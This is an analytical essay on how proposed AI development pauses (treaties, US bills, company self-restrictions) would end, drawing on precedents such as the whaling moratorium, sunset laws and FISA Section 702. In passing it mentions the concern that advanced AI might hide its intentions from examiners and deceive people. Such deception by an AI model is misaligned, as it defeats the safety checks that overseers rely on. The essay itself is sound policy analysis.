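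The AI Futures Project proposes that the United States pause first and negotiate afterwards. Lifland argues that stopping AI research and development would buy time and show China that the United States was serious. He would then seek an international slowdown, based on either MIRI's draft or his own group's *AI 2040: Plan A*. The aim is to prevent existentially dangerous AI until people know "with high confidence" how to build it safely.

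Plan A also addresses what would happen if a deal collapsed. During a long slowdown, both countries could accumulate chips that they were not using to develop better models, and those chips could allow extremely fast progress if the deal ended. Plan A therefore includes "mutually assured compute destruction", according to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. The plan also calls for all AI research to be public during the agreement, partly to make cheating easier to spot.

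The pause in Lifland's plan could also end if negotiations failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race whatever happened. The United States would then resume development as slowly as it could without losing its lead. Officials in Washington would have to judge whether both conditions had been met. The nuclear testing pause of 1958 similarly depended on what rivals did. Some AI executives have said that their support for starting a pause depends on rivals too. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support one if he knew that other companies and countries were also pausing. Presumably his support would end if one of them resumed.

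### A treaty that would expire

Finke proposes a treaty that would end by default. He assumes China and the members of NATO agree to cap the computing power used to train a model. During the first five years, a new organisation would work out what conditions developers must meet before governments raise the cap. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. The governments would then have to agree to them. If they couldn't, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end.

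Under this arrangement, a government that wanted the cap to end could refuse both the conditions and the extension. By contrast, MIRI's draft lets a council member that wants to keep the limits refuse to amend them. Finke recognizes that one government might hold out, and suggests that the treaty could instead require agreement from only some members. The WTO could have kept its ban on digital duties under such a rule.

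He leaves approval to governments because he worries that an independent body might set conditions they would find too strict or too lax. That is probably realistic, though it means the experts who know most about the risks could only make proposals. The whaling commission's scientists were in the same position when they recommended their formula for catch limits.

A member could also leave early, with four months' notice, if extraordinary events required it. Finke bases the notice period on the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre, about four months. If a country outside the treaty suddenly acquired enough chips to catch up, members could leave in time to stay ahead. If no such country existed, he would drop the withdrawal clause.

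Finke rates a fixed time limit highly for being easy to verify and having precedents, but poorly for accuracy, because the date does not depend on how dangerous AI is by then. Developers who expected the treaty to lapse could also spend the last months preparing to restart. The two-stage design is meant to help with accuracy by giving the organisation five years to replace the date with something better, but it does less to stop developers from preparing to restart.

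He also looked at how earlier treaties on weapons, climate and the ozone layer end. None of those he surveyed set a specific condition for ending the whole treaty. They mostly cover members that want to leave before the goal has been reached. The whaling decision was therefore fairly normal in having no such condition, though many of those treaties were meant to be permanent.

### Until there are rules

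*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter from AI company employees, asks only for tools to slow AI and does not ask anyone to stop. It therefore does not specify how long a slowdown should last or what would end it, and leaves both decisions to whoever uses the tools. As Stan reported, its signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it.

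A week later the AI Futures Project published four options for using such tools in the United States. The simplest is a temporary ban on improving frontier models, including those used only internally. To enforce it, the government could require companies to use their computing power only to run existing models for customers, and to leave any spare chips idle. Companies would keep most or all of their revenue but could not train a better model. They could still prepare for a restart, for example by generating training data, and their engineers could find ways to run existing models more cheaply.

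The group regards this option as a stopgap until the government can introduce rules that let training resume, and has suggested two sets.

- **Limits on computing power.** Companies would spend at least 70% of it on outside customers and 25% on safety research that they publish. The remaining 5% could go towards better models. Publication is meant to remove the temptation to pass off other research as safety work, because competitors would see the results too.
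- **Limits on AI researchers.** Companies could use AI to help develop new models only if the AI doing the work had finished training at least nine months earlier.

This gives the pause a more definite ending than "until AI is safe". The rules already exist in outline, and auditors could check most of them by counting chips or looking at dates. But the group has not proposed a deadline for finishing them. The Swiss Parliament likewise kept its moratorium on genetically modified crops while striking out the rules that would have allowed them to return.

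An American pause might also have to end before the rules were ready. The AI Futures Project estimates that if the United States paused, China would take about a year to catch up. It says the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. That condition works as a review trigger, but the group has not specified how close to dominance China would have to come.

The most detailed proposal in Congress is the bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026. It would immediately pause work on advanced AI. The bill defines advanced AI as systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). That limit is ten times higher than MIRI's, so a company could still train a model the size of DeepSeek-R1. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

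The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call reported that they would have to submit their plans before starting development and get final approval before releasing a model to the public.

How soon the pause would end depends partly on what counts as a working department. Stan writes that it must be "fully staffed", while Sanders and Casar write in their summary that it must be "up and running". Few government departments fill every post, so Stan's wording could keep the pause going for years after the rules were finished. Sanders and Casar's summary also leaves out who would declare the condition met. Such details mattered in the pause on dangerous pathogen research, which continued after its new policy was published.

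The department would have some reason to finish its work, since it would have little to license until the pause ended. But it would need money from Congress and a president willing to appoint its leaders. An opponent of AI development could extend the pause by delaying the money or the appointments. President Trump tends to favor AI development and has resisted calls for more oversight. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

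The same bill would permanently ban superintelligence, and only a new law could end that ban. The permanent ban might matter more than the pause, because it could stop some companies from training better models even after the pause ended. The sponsors define superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and Amodei writes that AI is already "surpassing human capabilities in domain after domain". A strict regulator could therefore decide that the permanent ban covers many of the models delayed by the pause. Casar also said that the bill bans systems with warning signs of superintelligence, such as the ability to deceive people, modify their own functions or help design weapons.

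American companies do not need a licence to train a model, so none of these proposals is a licensing freeze like California's on nuclear plants. The Sanders and Casar bill would create a charter, similar to a licence, and stop advanced development until the department could issue one. A separate bill that Sanders introduced in March, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4214* (2026), comes closer to a freeze because it would halt the construction of new data centres.

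That halt would last until Congress enacts legislation that "safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence". Congress could meet this condition itself, unlike California with its nuclear freeze. But people could easily disagree about which law would be good enough. The September bill might qualify if it passed. A weaker law might satisfy the legislators who wrote it, while supporters of the freeze insisted that the public was still in danger.

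### Waiting periods and risk limits

Although Amodei rejects a general pause, he has proposed a series of short ones. A company that had trained a much more capable model would have to wait before using it to improve future frontier models. The wait would be 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified government agency could make it substantially longer. He wants to prevent each AI from building a better successor without people understanding or intervening in the process.

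Each wait would end automatically, so the company could go ahead unless the agency extended the wait before it ran out. The agency could do this alone, whereas supporters of the Swiss GM ban had to win a vote. How often the rule applied would depend on what counts as "significantly greater capabilities". A company might avoid a wait by improving its models in smaller steps, unless the agency added the steps together.

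Lifland's group modelled a 60 to 90 day wait that began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, however small. In its median result, the waits delay AI that can fully automate AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that the waits would add up to a modest delay. The group's own version has a minimum wait of nine months, which is three to four and a half times as long as the wait it modelled.

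Amodei also wants the government to be able to block a model's release, or its training and use inside a company, if the risk to the public is unacceptable. He says officials should follow a well-defined process so that they don't make arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports giving the government this power, but thinks arguments over individual decisions are unavoidable because the science of assessing the risks is immature. A company whose model the government had blocked would need to know what to change before it could try again, and could easily end up negotiating those changes with the government.

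Under the last of the AI Futures Project's four options, independent assessors with access to a company's systems would estimate the chance that its work leads to an existential catastrophe. The company could continue only while the estimate stayed below a limit, such as 1% a month. A company over the limit would have to reduce the risk before continuing. Of all the proposals, this one comes closest to the whaling scientists' formula, because it bases permission on an estimate and applies to each company separately.

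The example shows how much risk the group thinks it may have to accept. If three companies each ran a 1% risk of catastrophe every month, the combined chance would pass 40% after about 17 months. The group chose this level of risk because it assumed a 75% chance of catastrophe if development went at full speed, and thought the United States could reduce this to around 40% while staying ahead of China. It acknowledges that aviation regulators require a risk closer to one in a billion per hour of flight.

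The estimates would also be far less reliable than a count of whales. Assessors would have to predict what the next model might do, and companies would press them to be optimistic. In August the group considered this the ideal system if the government could run it well, but thought it would take longer to prepare. By December the group had published a post arguing this kind of pacing was not the right approach for now, and Lifland preferred caps on the computing power companies use for AI research.

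### Anthropic's restrictions on itself

Anthropic's delay in pretraining its next model is due to end in January 2027 and is partly meant to give the company time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

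Like the signatories of the 2023 letter, the company announced a minimum length for its pause, "at least" six weeks. It therefore plans to resume in January but has not promised to. Anthropic is its own certifier, so it can shorten or extend the pause. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Competitors do not have to pause too, which gives Anthropic a reason to keep any extension short.

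Anthropic is also trying out a shorter version of Amodei's waiting period. After training a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using it for research to improve the capabilities of future models. Lifland's group expects this rule would delay automated AI research by about two weeks and automated office work by about four weeks if developers followed it throughout the period of rapid progress. Lifland values the rule partly as practice. Anthropic's engineers will have to work out which uses of a model count as research to improve capabilities, as would a regulator enforcing the longer wait.

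Anthropic has also stopped the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The halt has no end date, and Anthropic itself decides when the filters have improved enough. The company can still train models and use them internally, so its capabilities can keep advancing during the halt. Any customers who want the newest model will probably press Anthropic to end the halt early.

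Amodei believes people can build AI safely, but writes of his company that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Such a pause would have no fixed length and would presumably end if the company's leaders changed their minds again.

### The same gaps as the whaling text

The table compares the main proposals. Where a measure would last until somebody acts, it continues by default.

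| Proposal | What stops | For how long | What would end it | Who decides | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | Training models more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | Time, and perhaps safety protocols | Each laboratory | Unclear after six months |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Developing superintelligence | No set term | Scientific consensus and public support | Nobody named | Continues |
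| MIRI's draft treaty, 2025 | Training above 10^24 operations, and some research | Unlimited | An amendment, or higher thresholds | The Executive Council | Continues |
| Finke's treaty, 2026 | Training above an agreed computing limit | Five years, or seven if extended | Expiry, or agreed conditions for raising the limit | Member governments | Lapses |
| Lifland's pause, leading to Plan A or MIRI's treaty | US AI research and development | No set term | A deal with China, or failed talks | The US government | Continues |
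| AI Futures Project's stopgap | Improving frontier models | No set term | Rules that let training resume | The US government | Continues |
| Sanders and Casar's pause | Developing models trained with 10^25 operations or more | No set term | A working department with rules in place | Probably the new department | Continues |
| Sanders and Casar's superintelligence ban | Building or deploying superintelligence | Permanent | A new law | Congress | Continues |
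| Sanders's data-centre bill | Building new data centres | No set term | A law that protects the public from AI | Congress | Continues |
| Amodei's waiting period | Using a new model to improve later ones | 60 to 90 days for each model | The date | An agency can extend it | Ends |
| Anthropic's training delay | Pretraining its next model | At least six weeks, to January 2027 | Better security and alignment | Anthropic | Training is due to start in January |
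| Anthropic's waiting period | Using a new model for capabilities research | 14 days for each model | The date | Anthropic | Ends |
| Anthropic's release halt | General release of new frontier models | No set term | Better filters against misuse | Anthropic | Continues |

The 1982 whaling decision had no end date, no measurable criterion for ending the ban and no one assigned to certify that the criterion had been met. The Statement on Superintelligence also lacks all three, as do the articles on revision and duration in MIRI's draft treaty. The draft's review clause is very similar to the whaling commission's. The treaty's drafters say openly that they want it to be hard to loosen, so the gaps are less likely to mislead signatories. A government that joined believing the ban was temporary would still have nothing in those articles to rely on.

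Lifland's pause and the AI Futures Project's stopgap each have a clear decision-maker but no end date. The stopgap has the more definite exit condition, because officials can finish a set of rules more easily than they can finish making AI safe. The same is true of Sanders and Casar's pause, though the summary of their bill does not name the certifier. Sanders's data-centre bill also has no end date, and its condition is almost as open to argument as the whaling commission's "comprehensive assessment". The permanent ban on superintelligence avoids the whaling problem because its sponsors do not present it as temporary.

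Anthropic's release halt has no end date, but someone is assigned to certify when it can end. The two waiting periods and Finke's treaty end on set dates, whether or not anyone has made AI safer by then.

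## Would an AI pause end? The arguments and the evidence

Most of the AI pauses proposed since 2023 would continue until somebody acted to end them. People who predict whether anyone would act tend to pick the ban that suits their case. The whaling moratorium suggests that a pause could last for decades, but most of the paused gene-splicing experiments resumed after seven months. Research that tracks many policies, chosen without regard to how long they lasted, is a better place to start.

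### Close votes a century later

The economist Zach Freitas-Groff studied more than 800 policies that American states had put to referendums since 1900. Each result was within 2.5 percentage points of the share needed to pass, usually 50%. He checked whether each policy, or some version of it, was in force in later decades.

Close votes are useful because they resemble an experiment. A proposal that gets 51% of the vote is about as popular as one that gets 49%, and something as minor as the weather on polling day can decide whether it passes. If proposals that narrowly passed are much more likely to be law decades later than those that narrowly failed, popularity can't be the main reason, so passing must have made the difference.

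Policies that narrowly passed were about 40 percentage points more likely to be in force 20, 40 or even 100 years later than policies that narrowly failed, according to *Zach Freitas-Groff*, a Stanford IRiSS profile of his work. After a century, just under 80% of the first group were in force, compared with just under 40% of the second. Many of the failed policies passed in the first few decades after their defeat, but then the gap stopped closing.

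The 40-point gap measures how much winning the vote matters. The 80% is more relevant to whether a measure will ever end, because it means that only a little over a fifth of the policies were gone after a hundred years.

Freitas-Groff thinks these policies last mainly because people stop paying attention to them. States vote on an issue when interest in it is unusually high, and interest then falls. He found no evidence that voters changed their minds once a policy was in place, or that policies created their own supporters.

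An AI pause would probably get less protection from neglect. In his data, a policy's expected effect on the state budget did not predict how long it lasted. But policies that directly affected more people, or that had more news coverage before the vote, were somewhat less durable. A halt to AI development would affect a great many people, and journalists would be unlikely to forget about it. (Neglect did not save the whaling moratorium either, since members fought over it for decades.)

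He also found hints that policies don't last as long when legislators can adjust them incrementally, as they can with taxes. Many proposed AI pauses depend on a numerical limit, such as the amount of computing power a company may use to train a model. Legislators who could not agree to repeal a pause might still agree to raise the limit, so the pause could weaken without formally ending.

The results for Congress and for other countries look similar, but the samples are much smaller. A bigger problem is that most of this evidence comes from US states. A state that restricts an industry may lose business to its neighbours, but it doesn't have to worry that they will overtake it militarily.

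### Laws with an expiry date

Congress also passes many laws that expire unless it renews them. In *Temporary Legislation*, Gersen (2007) recommends using such laws more often for newly recognised risks. One of his examples is the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, under which the government agreed to share insurers' losses from terrorist attacks. Congress has since renewed the act at least four times.

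Kysar (2011), a critic of temporary laws, argues that expiry dates tend not to give legislators better information or more flexibility. The Swiss ban on GM crops partly supports her, since Parliament renewed the ban even after the research it had waited for arrived.

Legislators sometimes give a law an expiry date that they hope will never take effect. *Sunsets Are for Suckers* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) describes how Congress gave many of its 2017 tax cuts an end date, which lowered their projected ten-year cost from $2.2 trillion to $1.5 trillion. Critics called this a trick because they expected a later Congress to keep the cuts. In 2025 Congress made most of the expiring income tax cuts permanent.

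By contrast, Congress let the 1994 ban on assault weapons expire in 2004. The ban had a ten-year limit, so its opponents only had to stop a renewal from passing. Attempts to bring it back have failed. In one respect the ban is closer to an AI pause than the tax cuts are, because it stopped companies from selling something many people wanted to buy.

It is not clear that including an end date would help supporters of a pause win over doubters. Underhill and Ayres asked 1,639 American adults to read about a proposed health law. Some read a version with no end date, some read one with a fixed end date, and others read one whose expiry depended on an evaluation. The end dates did not raise support overall. They made liberals more willing to accept a conservative law but did not make conservatives more willing to accept a liberal one. The participants were ordinary citizens in 2019, not legislators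 bargaining over a bill, so the result may not carry over to Congress. If it does, the people drafting an AI pause have less reason to include an end date than they might think.

### Reviews in Texas and surveillance in Washington

Texas probably has the best long-running record of what happens when expiry is the default. The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Report to the 89th Legislature* (2025) explains that many state agencies cease to exist on a date set by law unless the legislature passes a bill to continue them, typically for another 12 years. The commission reviews each agency before that date and recommends what to do.

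Texas has carried out 603 sunset reviews since 1977. According to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews*, the state has abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright, and abolished another 54 but moved their work elsewhere. Outright abolition therefore followed about 7% of reviews, or 16% if the transfers count.

The rate is higher among agencies that faced abolition, because some of those reviewed were never at risk. Nine of the 12 agencies in the latest round were not subject to abolition, according to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Final Results of Sunset Reviews 2024-25* (2025). Even so, most agencies survive. The deadlines have led to change more often than abolition, because about 80% of the commission's recommendations since 2001 have become law.

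Other states had a similar experience. The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* summarises Jones and Quandt's study of about 60 years of state data. Early reviews eliminated some weak agencies, and the rest then learned how to survive a review. The study's main estimate is that sunset laws raised income per person by about 27% within ten years. That is too large to take at face value, and it shrinks considerably when the researchers drop states that are hard to compare. It is easier to believe their more modest point that an expiry date achieves little unless people think the legislature might let it take effect.

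The Texas figures may overstate how often legislators would renew a ban. An agency provides services that people would miss, while a ban mostly takes something away, so a ban should be easier to let expire.

Until 2026, the expiry date of Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act looked like another that never took effect. Section 702 lets US agencies collect foreigners' communications from American phone and internet companies. Congress passed it in 2008 with an automatic repeal date, and each renewal set a new one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act*. The 2024 renewal ran until April 2026, and two short extensions that spring moved the deadline to 12 June, according to the Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027*.

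Then the House failed to pass another extension, and the law lapsed for the first time. EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026), from a privacy group that wants the law reformed, blames Republican leaders for refusing to allow votes on changes. The main dispute was whether agencies should need a warrant to search the data for Americans' communications. As with the WTO's ban on digital duties, the law could lapse even though many people who disagreed about its terms wanted some version of it.

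The surveillance continued anyway, because orders already in force remain valid until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*, and a court had approved the programme until March 2027. Companies that refused to comply risked fines of $250,000 a day, Michigan Public (2026) reported. In November the heads of the intelligence agencies and the attorney general asked Congress to restore the law. By 18 November Congress had not decided whether to do so through the annual defence bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

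Congress may have found it easier to miss the deadline because so little would change immediately. But if an AI pause lapsed, companies could start training the same day unless its drafters had included a similar transition.

### Why the best-known bans are the long ones

Long bans are easier to notice than short ones, which makes bans in general look more durable than they are. Suppose governments begin ten pauses every year, nine lasting one year and one lasting fifty. After fifty years, nine short pauses and fifty long ones are in force at any time. About 85% of the pauses in force are then long, although only 10% of the pauses started each year are long.

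Memory probably adds to the effect. The whaling moratorium returns to the news whenever the commission meets, but few people outside the nuclear industry remember that American regulators stopped issuing reactor licences in 2012 and started again two years later. Nobody campaigns against a pause that ended roughly on time, and people looking for temporary bans that became permanent won't find it.

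The bias is only partial, because some short pauses are famous too. Scientists still cite the gene-splicing pause as a model of responsible behaviour. Historians also write about pauses that collapse in a crisis, as the nuclear test moratorium did in 1961.

Freitas-Groff avoided this problem by choosing policies based on how close the vote was, not on what happened later. But referendums mostly decide ordinary laws that nobody presents as temporary. A full list of temporary bans, including little-known ones, would be better evidence about AI than either his data or the famous cases. Without one, we can still learn from whaling how a ban survives when most of those voting no longer agree with it, but not how often that happens.

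### Reasons to expect a long pause

In 2023 Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who later co-founded a company that aims to automate work, argued that an AI pause could easily become indefinite. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that governments would impose open-ended restrictions that held back advanced AI for more than ten years.

Barnett divided past moratoria into those that governments or scientists soon lifted and those that became lasting bans. He put human cloning and germline editing (changing genes that a child will later pass on) in the second group. Many countries prohibit both. Since 2015, the US Congress has barred regulators from considering trials that would use gene-edited embryos to start a pregnancy. The restriction is a clause in an annual spending bill and would lapse if Congress left it out, but Congress has kept renewing it.

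These bans have lasted, but they frustrate relatively few people. Most couples who want to avoid passing on a genetic disease can have doctors screen their embryos instead, and hardly anyone needs to clone a person. AI companies, by contrast, already have customers who would notice if the products stopped improving.

His other examples are weaker. Barnett counted the 1958 halt to nuclear tests as a moratorium that became permanent, though it had collapsed two years before the 1963 treaty. He also cited Germany, which suspended part of its nuclear programme for three months after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and ended up closing all its reactors. But Germany had decided in 2002 to phase out nuclear power and had postponed the closures only in 2010, so the three-month pause mainly helped to restore an old policy.

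Barnett's argument from the nature of AI is better than his argument from history. People worry that an advanced AI might hide its intentions, even from experts who examine it closely. If companies have to prove that a system is safe before a pause can end, Barnett doubts they could do so in six months and thinks it might take decades. The whaling commission's scientists had an advantage here, since they could count whales.

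This is a serious objection to any pause that lasts until AI is safe, but a weaker one to a pause that lasts until a government has written rules. A government could let work restart before anyone had proved it harmless, as happened with gene-splicing in 1975. It could allow independently tested models under strict supervision and keep the ban on the rest. Whether that would be wise depends on how good the tests are.

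Public opinion could also keep a pause going. Barnett expected attention to AI's risks to grow as the systems improved, and he thought people with other worries, such as losing their jobs, might take over a pause that safety researchers had started. Something like this happened in Switzerland, where the case for banning GM crops moved from safety to the marketing of Swiss food. Voters may also not miss benefits they have never had, since patients, for example, won't know that a paused model could have helped to cure their disease.

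On the other hand, people who fear for their jobs and people who fear extinction want different things once a pause is in place. Those worried about jobs may care little about a research model used only inside a laboratory. The coalition could split when the government proposes rules that satisfy one side, as Swiss retailers and some farmers broke away when genome editing arrived.

Some organisations would benefit from a freeze. Underhill and Ayres point out that those who gain from a temporary law, or come to rely on it, are likely to help get it renewed. With AI, these might include auditors, the staff of a new regulator, and companies whose current models sell well. A company with the best model would no longer have to spend billions on replacing it.

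The companies' interest is less clear than it looks, though. If the law stops everyone at the same level of capability, the leader loses its advantage as others reach that level, and all of them then have to compete on price. Regulators' incentives also vary. The American nuclear regulator worked to end its own freeze because issuing licences was a large part of its job. An AI regulator that mainly approved new models would have the same incentive, while one that mainly policed a ban would not.

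### Reasons to expect an early end

By 1982 whaling was a small and shrinking business, and few governments had much to lose by stopping it. AI companies and their investors have far more at stake, because many of them expect AI to do a large part of the world's work. If they are even partly right, each year of a pause would cost more than the whaling industry ever earned. The companies and investors could spend heavily on lobbying to end the pause.

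That pressure might take time to build. Under the simplest pause that the AI Futures Project has suggested, companies could use all their chips to serve customers, so they would lose growth before they lost income. Freitas-Groff's finding about state budgets is also a reason not to assume that expensive policies are short-lived. California has kept its nuclear freeze for fifty years, even though electricity is a large market. But California could buy power elsewhere or generate it in other ways, whereas a better AI model has no obvious substitute.

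Rivalry with China is the strongest reason to expect a purely American pause to be short. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at about four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Catching up would take longer than the current lead suggests because Chinese companies learn a lot from American ones, partly by training their models on the outputs of American models, and they would have less to learn from during a pause.

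The group concludes that a national pause could buy "at most a year or so", but its members see ways it could last longer or do more good. China might slow down too, because its leaders also want AI to be safe. American companies could use the time to protect their models from theft. If China would otherwise steal each new model soon after it was finished, a pause might even leave the United States further ahead. These hopes are plausible, but an American president would have to decide whether to rely on them while China was closing the gap.

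A pause can continue despite a rival's progress, as the American halt on nuclear testing did in the mid-1990s. But a lead of several months in AI is much easier to lose than the American lead in test data was.

Falling computing costs would make any pause harder to enforce. Barnett estimated in 2023 that 10^24 computing operations, the training limit in MIRI's draft treaty, cost about $1 million. The price of computing has tended to halve every two to three years. If that continues, the same number of operations would cost about $60,000 by 2033, which a small company could afford.

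Better methods matter even more. Barnett cited an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance in image recognition had been halving about every nine months. At that rate, a model that needed ten times the legal limit would fit under it after two and a half years. The government would have to keep lowering the limit, which would restrict more and more ordinary computing.

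Those rates come from a period when researchers were free to publish and companies were competing to improve. A pause that also restricted research would lower them, though nobody knows by how much. To restrict research, governments would have to control who works on which ideas, and Barnett thinks that doing this worldwide for decades would require something close to a global police state.

His critics replied that governments would sooner give up the pause than build a police state. They are probably right, but if only an extreme regime could maintain a pause for decades, and few countries would accept such a regime, his argument suggests that the pause would more likely break down. Barnett accepted that his point could be read either way, since an indefinite pause might be impossible, or it might be possible but with terrible consequences.

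A change of government could also end a pause, especially one that rests on a president's order. President Trump revoked President Biden's main order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025. Laws are more durable because a new majority needs time and votes to repeal them, and most of the policies that Freitas-Groff followed must have outlived many governments. But a government that opposes a law can stop enforcing it without repealing it, and outsiders would find this harder to detect with AI training than with whaling ships.

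The number of countries taking part changes several of these arguments.

| Pressure on the pause | If only the United States pauses | If the United States and China pause together |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry | China catches up in about a year | Each side may suspect the other of cheating |
| Commercial interests | Companies risk losing customers to Chinese competitors | Companies lose growth but keep their position |
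| Cheaper training | American authorities have to police only their own territory, but progress continues abroad | Inspectors have to reach every country where someone could afford to train a model |
| A change of government | A new president or Congress can end the pause | Either country can leave, but it may need the other's consent to loosen the terms |
| The difficulty of proving AI safe | The pause will probably end before this matters | It could keep the pause in place for decades |

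Barnett's fear of an endless pause applies mostly to an international one. Competition with a rival country would limit a national pause, and the more serious worry is that it will end before anyone has used the time well. The AI Futures Project thinks an international agreement could gain "years and potentially decades". Its members regard that as the main attraction, while Barnett would see it as a reason not to join.

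### Is a long pause a failure?

People who think AI could kill everyone see nothing wrong with a pause that lasts decades if the danger does too. Supporters of stopping AI have compared the situation to a house fire, which the owner should put out before deciding when to use the stove again. On this view, asking how a pause will end is a distraction and may even be a way to prevent the pause.

The comparison works for an emergency measure lasting a few weeks. For a longer pause, those who impose it also have to decide what happens if nobody can later agree on a plan, and that decision is hard to reverse. Supporters of the whaling moratorium postponed deciding when whaling could resume, which largely settled the matter in favor of keeping the ban.

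How long a pause should last also depends on whose interests count. In a 2003 essay, the philosopher Nick Bostrom reasoned that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point could justify delaying new technology for more than ten million years. He was counting everyone who might ever live, and the delay would take up only a tiny part of a very long future.

In a 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, Bostrom considered only people alive now and reached a very different conclusion. All of them will die if nothing changes, and superintelligence might be able to cure ageing and disease. He therefore compared building it to a risky operation on a patient with a fatal illness. Under many of the assumptions he tried, the best course was to develop it quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. He also warned that badly designed pauses could do more harm than good.

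A rough calculation illustrates this second approach. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or roughly 0.75%. Suppose that superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths if it went well and kill everyone if it went badly. A one-year pause would then benefit people alive today, on balance, if it lowered the chance of disaster by more than about 0.75 percentage points. A ten-year pause would have to lower it by about 7 points.

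Whether a pause could achieve that depends partly on the initial risk. In a hypothetical example from the AI Futures Project, regulation reduces the risk from 75% to around 40%. A reduction of that size would justify a delay of a few decades even for people who care only about those now living. Someone who puts the initial risk at 2% could not justify even three years. The calculation also overstates the benefits of superintelligence, which would take time to cure anything and might not cure everything. A more realistic assumption would make longer pauses easier to defend.

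In either case, the value of a pause depends on how much people learn during it. Early work might reduce the risk quickly and later work might add less, as Barnett expects. Some researchers also doubt that they can learn much about controlling advanced AI without having it to study. If they are right, researchers would run out of useful work during a long pause at today's level of capability, and several short pauses at higher levels would be better. But a short pause at a dangerous level requires everyone to stop at the right moment, when they are most tempted to continue.

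Length alone doesn't show whether a pause has worked. A thirty-year pause during which the risk kept falling could be more successful than a two-year pause during which companies mostly waited. But the people running the pause would have to estimate the remaining risk, and they now disagree about it by a factor of ten or more.

### Restarting with a stockpile of chips

The way a pause ends could be dangerous. Chipmakers would probably continue to improve their products during a pause, since people use the same or similar chips for games, science and running existing AI models. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power a dollar bought in graphics chips doubled about every two and a half years. If that continued, the same budget would buy four times as much computing power after a five-year pause and sixteen times as much after ten.

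Without a pause, developers would have made that sixteenfold increase in steps and could have examined each model before building the next. After a long pause, they could make the increase in a single jump, which would be larger if researchers had devised new methods in the meantime.

Countries might also have built up a stock of idle chips, which the AI Futures Project calls "dry tinder". Its members think the problem is much worse for an international pause, which could last many years, than for an American one lasting about a year. During a short national pause, most chips would also be in use serving customers, though a company could switch them to training when the pause ended.

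Governments could lift the limit on computing power gradually. If they doubled the permitted amount every six months, developers would need two years to make up a sixteenfold increase. Progress would still be faster than if there had been no pause, but regulators could stop raising the limit if a model behaved badly. Governments could also restrict the number of chips people make or own. This would be more effective than a schedule, but it would cost far more and affect many people who have nothing to do with frontier AI.

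A schedule helps only if the pause ends by agreement. If one country withdraws, the others have a strong incentive to use all their chips at once. When the nuclear test moratorium collapsed in 1961, a burst of testing followed even though the nuclear powers had only plans and prepared sites, not a comparable stockpile.

Barnett argues that people would foresee this danger and keep extending the pause to avoid it. Each extension would add to the stockpile and make the next decision harder. He presents this as a reason to expect a pause to last, and it might last for a while. But rivalry and falling costs would keep weakening the agreement while its members put off a controlled restart. A pause that governments are afraid to end is therefore more likely to collapse, which is when the stockpile would do the most damage.

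## Writing an end into an AI pause

Governments would be less likely to get stuck in a pause if they agreed at the start how to end it. They should first decide what happens to the pause by default, because the default matters most when the rest of the plan fails.

### Continue or lapse

Suppose the pause has reached its deadline and the deciding body is deadlocked. Lapsing risks a dangerous restart, and continuing risks a needless wait. Continuing is the better default if

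p × E > (1 − p) × w × T

Here p is the chance that restarting is still too dangerous, and E is the net harm a restart would do in that case. The loss from each year of needless pause is w, and T is the number of years the deadlock is likely to last.

Suppose E is 500 and w is 10, so that restarting too early is as bad as 50 years of needless pause. If p is 20% and the deadlock is expected to last two years, the expected harm from lapsing is 0.2 × 500, or 100. The expected harm from continuing is 0.8 × 10 × 2, or 16, so the pause should continue. If p is 10% and the deadlock is expected to last 20 years, the expected harm is 50 from lapsing and 180 from continuing, so the pause should lapse.

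A twenty-year deadlock is plausible, given the whaling commission's record. Even then, continuing the pause is the better default if E is high enough. In the second case, that means a premature restart must be worse than 180 years of needless pause. People who think advanced AI could kill everyone will put the harm of a premature restart well above that, while people who expect accidents that society can recover from will not.

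The chance of a deadlock cancels out of the formula because it multiplies both sides equally. This assumes that the default doesn't affect that chance, but it probably does, since anyone who likes the default has a reason to block a decision. In the first case, though, deadlock would have to be more than six times as likely under a continuing pause to change the answer.

Drafters could also choose a compromise in which the pause continues for six months and developers may then take one limited step, such as training a model with twice as much computing power. In the table, this step is assumed to bring half the benefits of resuming and a fifth of the harm.

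| Default | Expected cost if p is 20% and the deadlock lasts 2 years | Expected cost if p is 10% and the deadlock lasts 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Lapse | 100 | 50 |
| Continue | 16 | 180 |
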